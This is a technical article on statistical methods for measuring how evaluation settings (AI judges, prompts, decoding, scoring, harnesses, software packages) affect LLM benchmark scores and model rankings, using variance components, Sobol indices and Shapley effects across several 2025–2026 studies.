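The usual standard error, the standard deviation across items divided by $\sqrt{N}$, does not account for this. Messing found it 53% to 70% too small in the safety data and a second application on political ideology. More data can also make the confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrow around the average for one judge and prompt. Messing simulated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts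 only 78% of the time.

The advice also depends on whether the three judges represent other judges that might be used. In an earlier calculation, Messing left out the variance due to the judge alone, which makes sense if no other judge will be used, and found that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by 39%. With that component included, the reduction is about 22%.

If the same judges grade two models with the same prompts, a judge's general leniency cancels out of the difference between the models' scores, as does the effect of the prompt. Any leniency toward one of the models remains, and the AILuminate analysis has no separate term for it. Because each item contains an answer from one of the four models, this favoritism is included in the item-by-judge interaction.

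Messing estimated a similar interaction, between model and harness, for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The framework treats different harnesses as different prompts. In 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses, the interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing added variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

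### A test with known answers, and the size of a pilot

MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, has an answer key and needs no judge. Messing ran three models on 200 of its questions with five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions within a subject category explained 43.4% of the variance of a single answer's score. The interaction between question and model explained 20.6%, noise 19.8%, and prompt wording alone 0.5%.

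The 0.5% is misleadingly small, like the judge component in the safety data. The prompt also interacts with the model, which adds 1.5%, and neither shrinks as the number of questions grows. If an evaluator measures one model's accuracy on 200 questions with one prompt, these components imply a total index of about 0.8 for the prompt.

One faulty prompt probably explains most of that. It omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses therefore hit the length limit before giving an answer. Messing later excluded it, and average accuracy under the other four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Without the faulty prompt, all the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average for the full design. Keeping it and scoring the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

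Messing then compared three ways to spend a fixed number of calls. The first asks each question three times with one prompt. The second asks as many different questions as possible once each, also with one prompt. The third, a guided design, starts with a pilot of 30 questions and uses the projection formula to choose what to add. It added the other 170 questions first, then more prompts. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the guided design's at every budget.

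The guided design also had roughly half the error of the second method, but only at large budgets. By then the second method had used all 200 questions, while the guided design could still average over more prompts. The full MMLU test set has about 14,000 questions, so an evaluator with access to all of them could keep adding questions for much longer. The result therefore applies more to small benchmarks, such as those with expert-written tasks, than to MMLU itself.

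To find the sources of variance, Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats (450 calls), and describes a smaller version with 180 calls. Both use a single judge, so neither can detect the judge effects that dominated the safety benchmark. A pilot with three judges and three temperatures takes 4,050 calls. It cost $16 in the ideology application, compared with $75 for the full study of 54,000 calls.

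That larger pilot correctly identified the main components. Its projection of the final error variance was within 6% of the full study's when judges chose between two answers, but 25.5% too low when they rated answers from 1 to 5. The pilot was a subset of the full data, so projections from a new sample would probably be somewhat less accurate. In simulations, using one model's components for another put the projected variance off by 55% to 154%, but the formula still identified the best improvement about nine times out of ten.

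### Submitting 27 versions and keeping the best

A developer can also exploit measurement error. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. If $K$ equally good variants each receive an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true one by an expected

$$E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \cdot \sigma$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal variables. For 27 variants, this is about two standard deviations.

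Messing estimated $\sigma$ by resampling 4,676 Arena matches under different scoring schemes. The gain is in Elo points, the leaderboard's rating unit. A lead of 56 points corresponds to winning about 58% of matches.

| Scoring scheme | Expected gain from 27 variants | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

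Averaging over judges and prompts reduces the gain by 43% in the first column and by more than 80% in the second. The median model in the sample had only 163 matches, so much of the error in the first column came from the choice of matches and voters. That error shrinks as votes accumulate, but the error from using a single judge and prompt remains.

The simulation probably overstates the risk on a leaderboard that someone else runs. If the operator grades all 27 variants with the same judge, that judge's general leniency raises every score equally, without favoring any variant. A developer can get the full gain only if it can also choose the judge and prompt, for example when publishing its own results.

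### How far the judge's share can move

Sobol indices change when an analyst transforms the output. Messing repeated the safety analysis on the logit scale, which replaces a probability $p$ with $\log(p/(1-p))$. The item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%, and the repeat-noise share fell from 28.5% to 1.8%.

Switching to the logit scale doesn't make judges matter twice as much. On that scale, the model fixes the noise variance at $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29. If that is 1.8% of the total variance, the item-by-judge effects have a standard deviation of about 12.6. An effect that large would raise a 50% chance of a "safe" verdict to 99.9997%. Most judges are consistent on most items, and the difference between 99.9% and 99.9999% is large on the logit scale but hardly affects the safe rate. An evaluator who reports a safe rate should use the shares on the probability scale.

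The ranking of the components can depend on the scale, although Messing concludes that it doesn't. In the safety data, the largest component is the same on either scale. But when judges chose between two answers in the ideology application, noise was the largest component on the probability scale, at 39.8%, and only the third largest on the logit scale, at 19.1%.

The answer format matters too. The judge and item-by-judge components together made up 14.5% of the variance when the judges rated 150 political answers for conservatism from 1 to 5, but about 50% when they instead picked one of two answers. Claude Haiku chose the first answer in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the configuration, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini in 55% to 71%. Because the judges differ this much, their average means little, even if an evaluator estimates it precisely.

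To check whether the disagreement on safety came from mixing strong and weak judges, Messing tested three panels of three judges on 24 of the items. The variance components for a single verdict give these total indices:

| Panel | Items | Judge | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three judges | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Three open-weight models | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

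The strongest judges disagreed most, which counts against the idea that weak judges cause the disagreement. But the original panel has an index of 0.24 on these 24 items and 0.46 on all 141, so the choice of items changes the result considerably. Because 94% of the verdicts on the full set were "safe", the sample may contain only a few items that are open to dispute, and the ranking of the panels could depend on those few.

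The prompt's share is probably a lower limit. Claude Haiku wrote the alternative wordings, keeping the same task and answer format, and Messing notes that such paraphrases may resemble each other more than instructions by different researchers would. The judges had to reply in at most 16 tokens. A judge that reasons at length before answering could be noisier, and because the model has no separate term for that variation, it would be counted in the residual.

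### Errors that all the judges share

Variance components measure only how much the judges differ. If every judge scored every item ten points too low, all the components and all the Sobol indices would stay the same.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found an error of this kind in essay grading. Twelve judges each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences in severity between judges explained 16.7% of the variance, and the interaction between judge and essay explained 14.3%. Adding a further 1% for the interaction between judge and essay topic gives the judge a total index of 0.32. As in the safety benchmark, averaging changes the judge's share of the variance. If one judge graded all the essays, the choice of judge would explain more than 95% of the variance of the average grade.

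Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human graders. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below, and the mean across judges was 88 points below. The standard deviation between judges was 64 points, so the projection formula would give the average of all twelve a standard error of about 18 points from the choice of judges. An evaluator who relied on that figure would badly underestimate the 88-point gap from the human average. The human grades came from online practice platforms and may be too generous. But Sunkavalli also tested eleven of the judges on four sets of English essays, each graded by two trained raters, and every judge was harsher than the raters on every set.

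More repeats or more judges of the same kind cannot remove a shared error, but human grades can reduce it. Sunkavalli shifted each judge's scores by its average difference from the human grades on a small sample. Using ten human-graded essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167, and using a hundred reduced it to 160. Most of the remaining error is disagreement about individual essays, which a constant shift cannot correct.

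Agreement between judges sometimes indicates that they are right. Messing compared how three AI judges and nine human raters detected propaganda in 50 answers about state institutions. The AI verdicts always matched the human majority on the third of the answers where they varied least across judges, prompts and temperatures, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. An evaluator could therefore send the most disputed items to human raters first, but should include some undisputed ones, because only those can reveal an error that all the judges share.

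## Evaluation settings that reverse model rankings

Many people use benchmarks to decide which of two models is better, so they care more about the order of the scores than the scores themselves. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compared three small open-weight models on five alignment benchmarks. Changing only the evaluation settings could reverse the order of at least two models on every benchmark, and on one benchmark it produced all six possible orderings.

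### Three models and 612 scores

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, all from 2024. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether it recognizes implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether it refuses harmless requests. Each benchmark had 292 or 295 items, and every configuration used the same ones.

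Li and colleagues varied four settings:

- the template, with a minimal version, one that assigns the model a role, one with detailed instructions, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning;
- decoding, which was either greedy (temperature zero) or random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7;
- the number of worked examples, which was 0, 3 or 5;
- scoring, which was either free-form, where the harness extracts the answer from the model's text, or by log-probability, where it picks the answer option that the model considers most probable.

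Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so it is paired only with greedy decoding. This leaves 36 free-form and 12 log-probability configurations. CrowS-Pairs works only with the log-probability configurations, which brings the total to 612 scores.

The rank-flip rate measures how often the settings reverse a comparison. If model A scores strictly higher than model B in $N_A$ of $C$ configurations, and B scores strictly higher in $N_B$, the rate is

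$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{C}$$

The rate is 0 if one of the models never wins, and at most 0.5. For one pair of models on TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations went against the majority, which gives a rate of 0.479. Two evaluators who each picked a configuration at random would disagree about which of those models is better roughly half the time.

The table shows the rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark. The shares of variance cover only the free-form configurations.

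| Benchmark | Model | Settings | Interactions | Rank-flip rate, free-form | Rank-flip rate, all | Orderings, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 0.361 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 0.250 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 0.361 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 0.361 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | – | – | – | – | 0.250 | 3 |

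The free-form scores cover a complete, balanced grid, so the model's share is its first-order index, and the settings' share is the sum of three first-order indices. The settings explain more than the model on three of the four benchmarks. Li and colleagues also report a second calculation that gives the settings smaller shares on three benchmarks, such as 12.4% on XSTest. The two calculations should agree on a complete grid if the software codes the inputs suitably, so the figures in the table are probably better.

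The interaction column pools five two-way interactions, some of which don't involve the model, so the total index of each setting is unknown. For the three settings as a group, the total index is 1 minus the model's first-order index, which gives values from 0.75 on TruthfulQA to 0.98 on ToxiGen. Noise probably contributes little to these values. Judging from the unexplained variance, it accounts for about 4 to 8 percentage points of each figure in the interaction column.

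### How robust the reversals are

A reversal can be trivial, since one more correct answer out of 295 is enough to change the order. Three equally good models would also often swap places by chance.

Some of the reversals are too large for that explanation. On TruthfulQA, with the minimal template, greedy decoding and no examples, free-form scoring ranked Yi first and Qwen last, with at least 15 points between adjacent models. Switching to log-probability scoring put Mistral first and Yi last. Li and colleagues repeated four TruthfulQA configurations on three random subsets of 80% of the items each, and the order never changed apart from one tie. This is a weak test because the subsets share most of their items.

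The scoring method explains many of the reversals on TruthfulQA. All 12 log-probability configurations gave the same order, while the free-form ones gave four different orders. The two methods arguably measure different things, since the first compares the probabilities a model assigns to the given options and the second scores what it writes. But on XSTest, free-form scoring alone produced all six possible orders. Five remained after excluding the highest temperature, which Li and colleagues considered less standard than the other decoding settings.

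Larger models were more stable on only some benchmarks. Across four basic configurations, XSTest scores varied by 35 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 7 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. On TruthfulQA, the range increased with model size, from 49 to 63 points. Two sizes of Yi showed the same pattern, but the study included no frontier models.

### Indices of the score difference

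The variance shares predict ranking reversals poorly. The choice of model explains 25.4% of the variance on TruthfulQA and only 1.8% on ToxiGen, yet the free-form rank-flip rate is the same on both. This can happen because a setting that raises or lowers every model's score equally can explain most of the variance without changing the ranking.

Suppose two models get these invented scores, and all four configurations are equally likely:

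| Configuration | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First template, with examples | 79 | 76 | 3 |
| First template, without examples | 77 | 78 | −1 |
| Second template, with examples | 63 | 60 | 3 |
| Second template, without examples | 61 | 62 | −1 |

For each model's score, the template has an index of 0.98 and the examples have an index of 0.02. An evaluator who fixes every input with an index below 0.05 would fix the examples and keep varying the template. But the examples determine which model wins, whatever the template, so fixing them would decide the comparison.

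The remedy is to analyze the difference instead. The evaluator runs both models on every configuration and applies the usual estimators to

$$d(x) = f_A(x) - f_B(x)$$

Each term in the decomposition of $d$ is the difference between the corresponding terms for the two models, so any effect that is the same for both cancels. In the example, the indices for $d$ are 0 for the template and 1 for the examples. As in any paired comparison, both models should answer the same items.

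An analysis that treats the model as an input contains the same information, but it is easy to miss because the interaction between model and examples accounts for only 1.5% of the variance. That interaction accounts for all the variance of the difference $d$, since no other term makes $d$ vary.

A setting can still have a large index for $d$ without being able to reverse the order. If model A were ten points better on average, the examples would keep their index of 1, but A would win every time. An evaluator who cares only about the winner can use that as the output, coded as 1 if A scores higher and 0 if B does. Without ties, the variance of this output is $\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the rank-flip rate.

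For such an output, the total index has a simple meaning. In Jansen's estimator, the squared difference between two runs is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't, so

$$S_i^T = \frac{P(\text{verdict changes when setting } i \text{ is redrawn})}{P(\text{verdict changes when all settings are redrawn})}$$

The same analysis works for a pass mark. Mistral scored above 50% on TruthfulQA in half of the 48 configurations, so whether it passed depended on the settings. But a verdict omits the size of the gap, so run-to-run noise can dominate the indices when two models are close.

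### Rankings of agents

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the same reasoning to leaderboards for AI agents. An agent's harness, which they call a scaffold, gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. For a benchmark with $n_I$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses, they define the reliability of the model ranking as

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n_I + \sigma_{MH}^2/n_H + \sigma_\epsilon^2/(n_I n_H)}$$

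Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ and $\sigma_{MH}^2$ are the variances due to the model's interactions with the task and with the harness, respectively, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the remaining variance. The harness's own variance does not appear because it cancels out.

Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. It was higher, at 0.935 to 0.994, when each model and its harness were ranked together as one system. A customer who will use a model in a particular harness needs only the system ranking, and can treat the interaction between model and harness as part of what the benchmark should measure.

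Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two harnesses rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577.

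Adding tasks does little to fix this. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. If the goal is to rank models across many kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Evaluators can also average over the settings. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single fixed setting can be unfair because different models do well under different settings, and proposes randomizing the settings for each item. But the average still depends on the input distribution. In the invented example, model A wins by 1 point on average if half the evaluations use examples, but model B wins by 0.6 points if only one in ten does.

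### Software packages and tools

An evaluator can report every setting and still get a different score from someone who uses other software. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used packages with the same nominal settings:

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ | – | 91.0% | 68.3% |

On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, HELM joins each answer to the question before ranking them, and Inspect compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The packages also use different prompts and may have drawn different items. HELM gave the lower of the two scores on TruthfulQA and the higher on BBQ, so neither package consistently gives higher scores. An evaluator could include the package as one input in a Sobol analysis, but its index would not separate the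 effects of scoring method, prompts and items. This test covered only one model, so it can't show whether the choice of package reverses rankings.

Software errors can also change scores. An earlier version of the SafetyRepro code shortened long prompts by cutting off the end, which contained the question. After the researchers fixed this and seven other errors, one score changed by 51 points.

For agents and engineering problems, access to tools can matter more than any of these choices. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark. Changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points on the benchmarks in that study, raising it for some types of task and lowering it for others.

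If evaluators allowed tools half the time, the 36-point drop from removing tools would contribute a variance of 324 squared points, compared with about 20 for a prompt effect of 9 points. If everyone allowed tools, the index for tool access would be zero. Scores with and without tools arguably measure different abilities, so reporting them separately may be better than averaging them. Whether removing tools also reverses a ranking depends on how far the competing models' scores fall.

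*Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes varying such choices together in a designed experiment to estimate their main effects and interactions, an approach it calls LLM evaluatology. The same model's accuracy ranged from near zero to about 90% depending on choices such as question format and maximum answer length, and model rankings could reverse. A length limit that cuts off answers could explain a score near zero, so a few broken configurations may account for part of the range. BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard that applies the framework, samples configurations of ten evaluation components.

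### Settings that exclude one another

Sobol indices require independent inputs. A complete grid with equal weights satisfies this, as *What determines the properties of Population III binaries?* (2026) explains for a set of astrophysical models. The four settings in the full SafetyRepro envelope are not independent, because log-probability scoring rules out sampling, which leaves only 48 of the 72 combinations in a complete grid.

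A smaller version shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are three equally likely configurations, and only the scoring method affects the score:

| Decoding | Scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Free-form | 60 |
| Greedy | Log-probability | 72 |
| Sampling | Free-form | 60 |

The scoring method alone determines the score, so changing the decoding method never affects it, and decoding has a total index of 0. However, the standard formulas give decoding a first-order index of 0.25, because the average score is 66 with greedy decoding and 60 with sampling. Scoring has a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 0.75. If the inputs were independent, neither first-order index could exceed its total index, and the first-order indices could not add up to more than 1.

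Another definition of the indices, based on covariances, always makes them sum to 1, but some can be negative, and a negative share of variance has no clear meaning. Hart and Gremaud give the example $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs are normal with variance 1. With a correlation of 0.5, each input has an index of 0.75, and their interaction has an index of −0.5, although the function just adds the inputs.

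The simplest response is to redefine the inputs. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their analysis of variance by using only the free-form configurations. Another option is to merge decoding and scoring into one setting with four values. With four templates and three example counts, this gives a complete grid of 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 configurations, so the usual indices apply.

When merging would combine too many settings, an analyst can calculate the indices over only the possible combinations. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (Kucherenko, Klymenko and Shah, 2016) does this by numerical integration or by drawing random combinations and discarding the impossible ones. The total index still shows which inputs can be fixed, even when inputs are dependent. In the example, the evaluator can safely fix decoding at greedy, the only value that works with both scoring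 methods.

The evaluator still has to test inputs together if they can substitute for each other. In Hart and Gremaud's example, two such inputs have total indices of 0.009 and 0.020, but the pair has a total index of 0.42. Hart and Gremaud recommend replacing a dropped dependent input with its expected value given the other inputs, instead of a constant. If each AI judge normally comes with its own prompt, this would mean running each judge with that prompt.

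### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the variance among dependent inputs so that the shares are never negative and always sum to 1. Imagine revealing the inputs one by one and recording how much each raises the share of variance explained. The Shapley effect of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders. With $d$ inputs, and $v(u) = \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x_u])/\mathrm{Var}(y)$ for the share explained by group $u$, it is

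$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\left[v(u \cup \{i\}) - v(u)\right]$$

In the decoding example, decoding explains 0.25 of the variance if it is revealed first and adds nothing if it is revealed after scoring. Its Shapley effect is therefore 0.125, and that of scoring is 0.875.

When the inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction's share of the variance equally among the inputs involved. In the first two-by-two evaluation example, the template has a total index of 0.89 and a Shapley effect of 0.67, and the few-shot setting has a total index of 0.56 and a Shapley effect of 0.33.

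Shapley effects are less suitable for screening. Decoding has an effect of 0.125 in the example because it often predicts the scoring method, so an evaluator with a cutoff of 0.10 would keep it needlessly. The calculation also involves every group of inputs, or 4,096 groups for twelve inputs, so analysts usually approximate it. Shapley effects differ from SHAP values, which divide a model's individual predictions among its inputs. Li and colleagues used SHAP values to find which setting drove each reversal.

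Existing leaderboards raise a similar problem. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) shows how to estimate first-order indices by fitting a surrogate to existing data. Evaluators would not need to run a new experiment, but the method assumes independent inputs. On a leaderboard, model and harness may be dependent, because developers may submit each model with the harness that suits it best. The surrogate would still predict scores for the missing model-harness combinations, with little or no data to support those predictions.

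### Correlated metrics in the Token Efficiency Index

Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, calculated Sobol indices for a 0-to-100 score of how efficiently organizations spend money on AI models. The score combines three metrics, whose total indices were 0.41 for the cache hit rate, 0.48 for the cache amortization ratio, and 0.26 for the share of usage that goes to expensive models. The first two metrics describe how well an organization reuses stored prompts.

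The amortization ratio had a first-order index of 0.69, above its total index of 0.48. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the ratio's correlation of −0.30 with the cache hit rate. But they write that the estimator samples each metric separately from its own distribution. The sampled metrics are therefore independent even if the original metrics were correlated, so correlation cannot explain the result.

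Estimation error is the more likely explanation. If the three total indices are correct, the first-order index of the amortization ratio must lie between 0.33 (1 − 0.41 − 0.26) and 0.48.

Because the metrics are correlated, sampling them separately creates combinations that may not exist in any real organization. The indices therefore describe an artificial population in which the metrics are unrelated.

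### Direct uses of Sobol indices in AI

A few other studies apply Sobol indices directly to machine learning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses total indices to explain the decisions of vision models. The inputs are image features, and a low total index means a feature is unimportant for the decision.

*A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution* (2025) comes closer to a benchmark analysis. The researchers trained and tested link-prediction models on 50 random pieces of a larger network. They then fitted a regression to the test scores and used it to calculate Sobol indices for the network's structural properties. Fifty scores are few for estimating these indices, and properties of the same network are often correlated.

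No published study seems to report total Sobol indices for a current frontier model's benchmark score, or for the difference between two such models' scores. The closest results are variance components, such as those for AI judges in the safety benchmark and those Hardy and colleagues estimated for agents, including versions of GPT-5.

For open models, such an analysis may not need any new runs. The free-form part of SafetyRepro contains 36 scores for each model on each of four benchmarks, enough to calculate the indices of every pairwise difference exactly for that grid. Li and colleagues plan to release these scores. Comparing two frontier models across six settings with 100 rows would require 700 configurations, or 800 with a dummy input to measure noise. With 800 configurations, each model would have to answer 240,000 times on a 300-item benchmark.

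## Prompt wording as an uncertain input

Prompt wording is harder to vary systematically than temperature, which is a number, or the judge, which an evaluator can pick from a short list. Wordings don't fall on a numerical scale, nobody can list all the acceptable ones, and evaluators have no agreed probabilities for them.

Analysts can treat the whole prompt as a single random factor, with each wording drawn from an unlimited set of possible wordings. Or they can split the prompt into named features, such as the answer format, the role assigned to the model, the order of the options and the number of worked examples, and compute a separate Sobol index for each.

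### One random factor or several named features

If the prompt is treated as a single random factor, its index is the share of the variance due to wording as a whole. This shows how much an evaluator would gain by averaging over more wordings, but not what to change in a prompt. Indices for named features are easier to act on, for example by using the same answer format throughout, but they leave out any feature that was not named.

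Let $p$ be the complete prompt and $z$ its named features. The variance due to the prompt alone then splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid p]) = \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid z]) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid p] \mid z)\big]$$

The last term comes from differences between wordings that share all their named features. Suppose two prompts assign a role and score 72 and 56, while two others assign no role and score 66 and 62. Both pairs average 64, so the role has an index of 0, although the choice of prompt explains all the variance. To estimate both terms, an evaluator needs several wordings for each combination of features.

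Someone also has to decide which wordings to allow. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, calls this decision substantive rather than technical. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing requires all variants to share the same task, answer format, and level of reasoning, so an instruction to think step by step is a separate factor, not another wording.

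### Neutral passages in sixteen languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A classifier trained on the cell's "for" and "against" passages then scored the neutral ones from −1 to 1.

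For each cell, the researchers drew ten different neutral prompts at random from 125 possible combinations. Each prompt combined one of five sentence frames (such as a request for a news article or an editorial), one of five aspects of the topic, and one of five neutral phrases (such as "about" or "regarding").

Differences between passages in the same cell made up 88.0% of the total variance. Language and its interaction with the topic made up 7.4%, and everything involving the model about 1.4%. For five of the models, the researchers also generated the neutral passages at temperature zero. The within-cell share at that setting was 86.8%, compared with 87.3% for the same models at 0.7.

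They conclude that the variation within cells comes from the prompts, not random sampling. These two figures don't prove it, because at temperature zero the model may simply repeat one arbitrary passage for each prompt. The cell averages at the two temperatures are better evidence, since they correlated at 0.88. If the differences within cells were pure noise, the variance components would imply a correlation of only about 0.6. The higher figure suggests that roughly 70% of the within-cell variance is a repeatable response to the prompt.

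Together, the named factors account for only 6.0% of the within-cell variance: 3.8% from the aspect, 1.1% from the neutral phrase and 1.0% from the frame. The effect of each complete prompt, averaged over all the models, accounts for at most 45.3%. Averaging eleven noisy scores would give about 9% even if the prompts had no shared effect, so the true figure is probably closer to 40%. That would leave about 30% for the effects of particular prompts on individual models.

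Once the language and topic are set, the three factors determine the entire text of the prompt, so the gap between 6% and 40% must come from interactions, either among the three factors or with the language and topic, rather than from a feature the researchers didn't name. For example, a translated phrase could have a slightly different tone in each language. With only ten of the 125 prompts in each cell, Amayuelas and colleagues could not separate these effects.

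The three factors have first-order indices of roughly 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 as shares of the total variance. An evaluator who applied a cutoff of 0.05 would fix all three, and therefore the whole prompt. But the prompt's total index is about 0.6 (70% of 88%), so for a single passage, fixing the prompt at random would produce a larger expected error than always predicting the mean.

Screening the features by their total indices would avoid this mistake. The existing data may allow a rough estimate of these indices, because each cell has, on average, about four pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one factor, and Jansen's estimator compares such pairs. The researchers would still need repeated passages from the same prompts to subtract the noise.

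Some of this variation isn't strictly about wording, since a news article and an editorial are arguably different tasks. Under Messing's rule, only the neutral phrases would count as wording, but even these affect the score. After correction for sampling noise, changing the phrase moved a cell's average score by 0.163, almost twice as much as changing the model (0.085) and more than half as much as changing the language (0.284).

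### The range of values sampled

Adding or removing a single value of an input can also change an index substantially. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analyzed 12,933 answers to questions about 20 brands and their industries, in eight languages and from three providers. An automatic classifier scored the sentiment of each answer.

| | All eight languages | Without English |
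|---|---|---|
| Language, share of variance | 26.49% | 5.07% |
| Brand, share of variance | 1.46% | 2.23% |
| Language, absolute variance | 0.01099 | 0.00073 |
| Brand, absolute variance | 0.00061 | 0.00032 |
| Total variance | 0.0415 | 0.0145 |

Leaving out English lowered the total variance by 65%. The brand's share of the variance rose even though its absolute variance fell by almost half, so an evaluator who compared only the shares would wrongly conclude that brands differ more in the other languages. The language share stayed between 26.8% and 28.0% when any other language was left out instead.

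The first-order index of language is about 0.24 when English is included and 0.04 when it is excluded, assuming that the languages in each analysis are the only ones of interest and are equally likely. The total indices are unknown because the statistical model does not separate interactions from the residual.

The classifier labeled 36.5% of the English answers negative, compared with 0.7% of the others. Its developers had trained it to judge sentiment in tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in that training data. Żatuchin therefore warns that the difference could come from the answers, the classifier or both. An evaluator who found a large index for language would first have to check the scoring method.

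The same problem arises with prompts. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts of existing benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the correct answer. For each kind of change, the table shows how many points of accuracy models lost under the worst variant, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
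|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

An evaluator who sampled only paraphrases would miss the effect of typos and conclude that prompt wording hardly affects Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that models may handle machine-written text more easily than rephrasings written by people.

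They also report that these changes can account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. This share is a total index for the prompt, because it includes the interaction between prompt and item. It is also an upper bound, because they ran each variant once and could not separate the prompt's effect from run-to-run noise.

Other studies found smaller prompt effects. Prompt wording explained little of the variance of single answers on AILuminate and MMLU. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that the prompt, including its interaction with the model, explained a small share of the variance, but it sampled only three kinds of prompt. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the prompt. Its output was the rank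 correlation between the models' scores and a gold standard. A prompt that makes a model harsher on every item leaves that correlation unchanged, so this output cannot show one of the most likely effects of rewording.

### Sampling many prompts

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat all meaning-preserving variants as equally likely and ask how many an evaluator has to draw. They call an evaluation reliable if its estimates of the mean and variance are each within 0.01 of the true value with a probability of at least 0.9. Their recipe has four steps:

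1. Choose the allowed error and the probability of exceeding it.
2. Define the set of variants, such as different instructions, output formats and worked examples.
3. Run a relatively cheap reference model on 100 random variants, treat the results as the truth, and find the smallest subset that meets the target.
4. Test all the models on that many variants and report the distribution of their scores.

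Estimating the mean this precisely takes about 11 variants if accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across variants, and about 68 if the standard deviation is 5 points. In the second case, the recipe would stop at about 50, because large subsets of the same 100 variants overlap so much that their averages vary too little.

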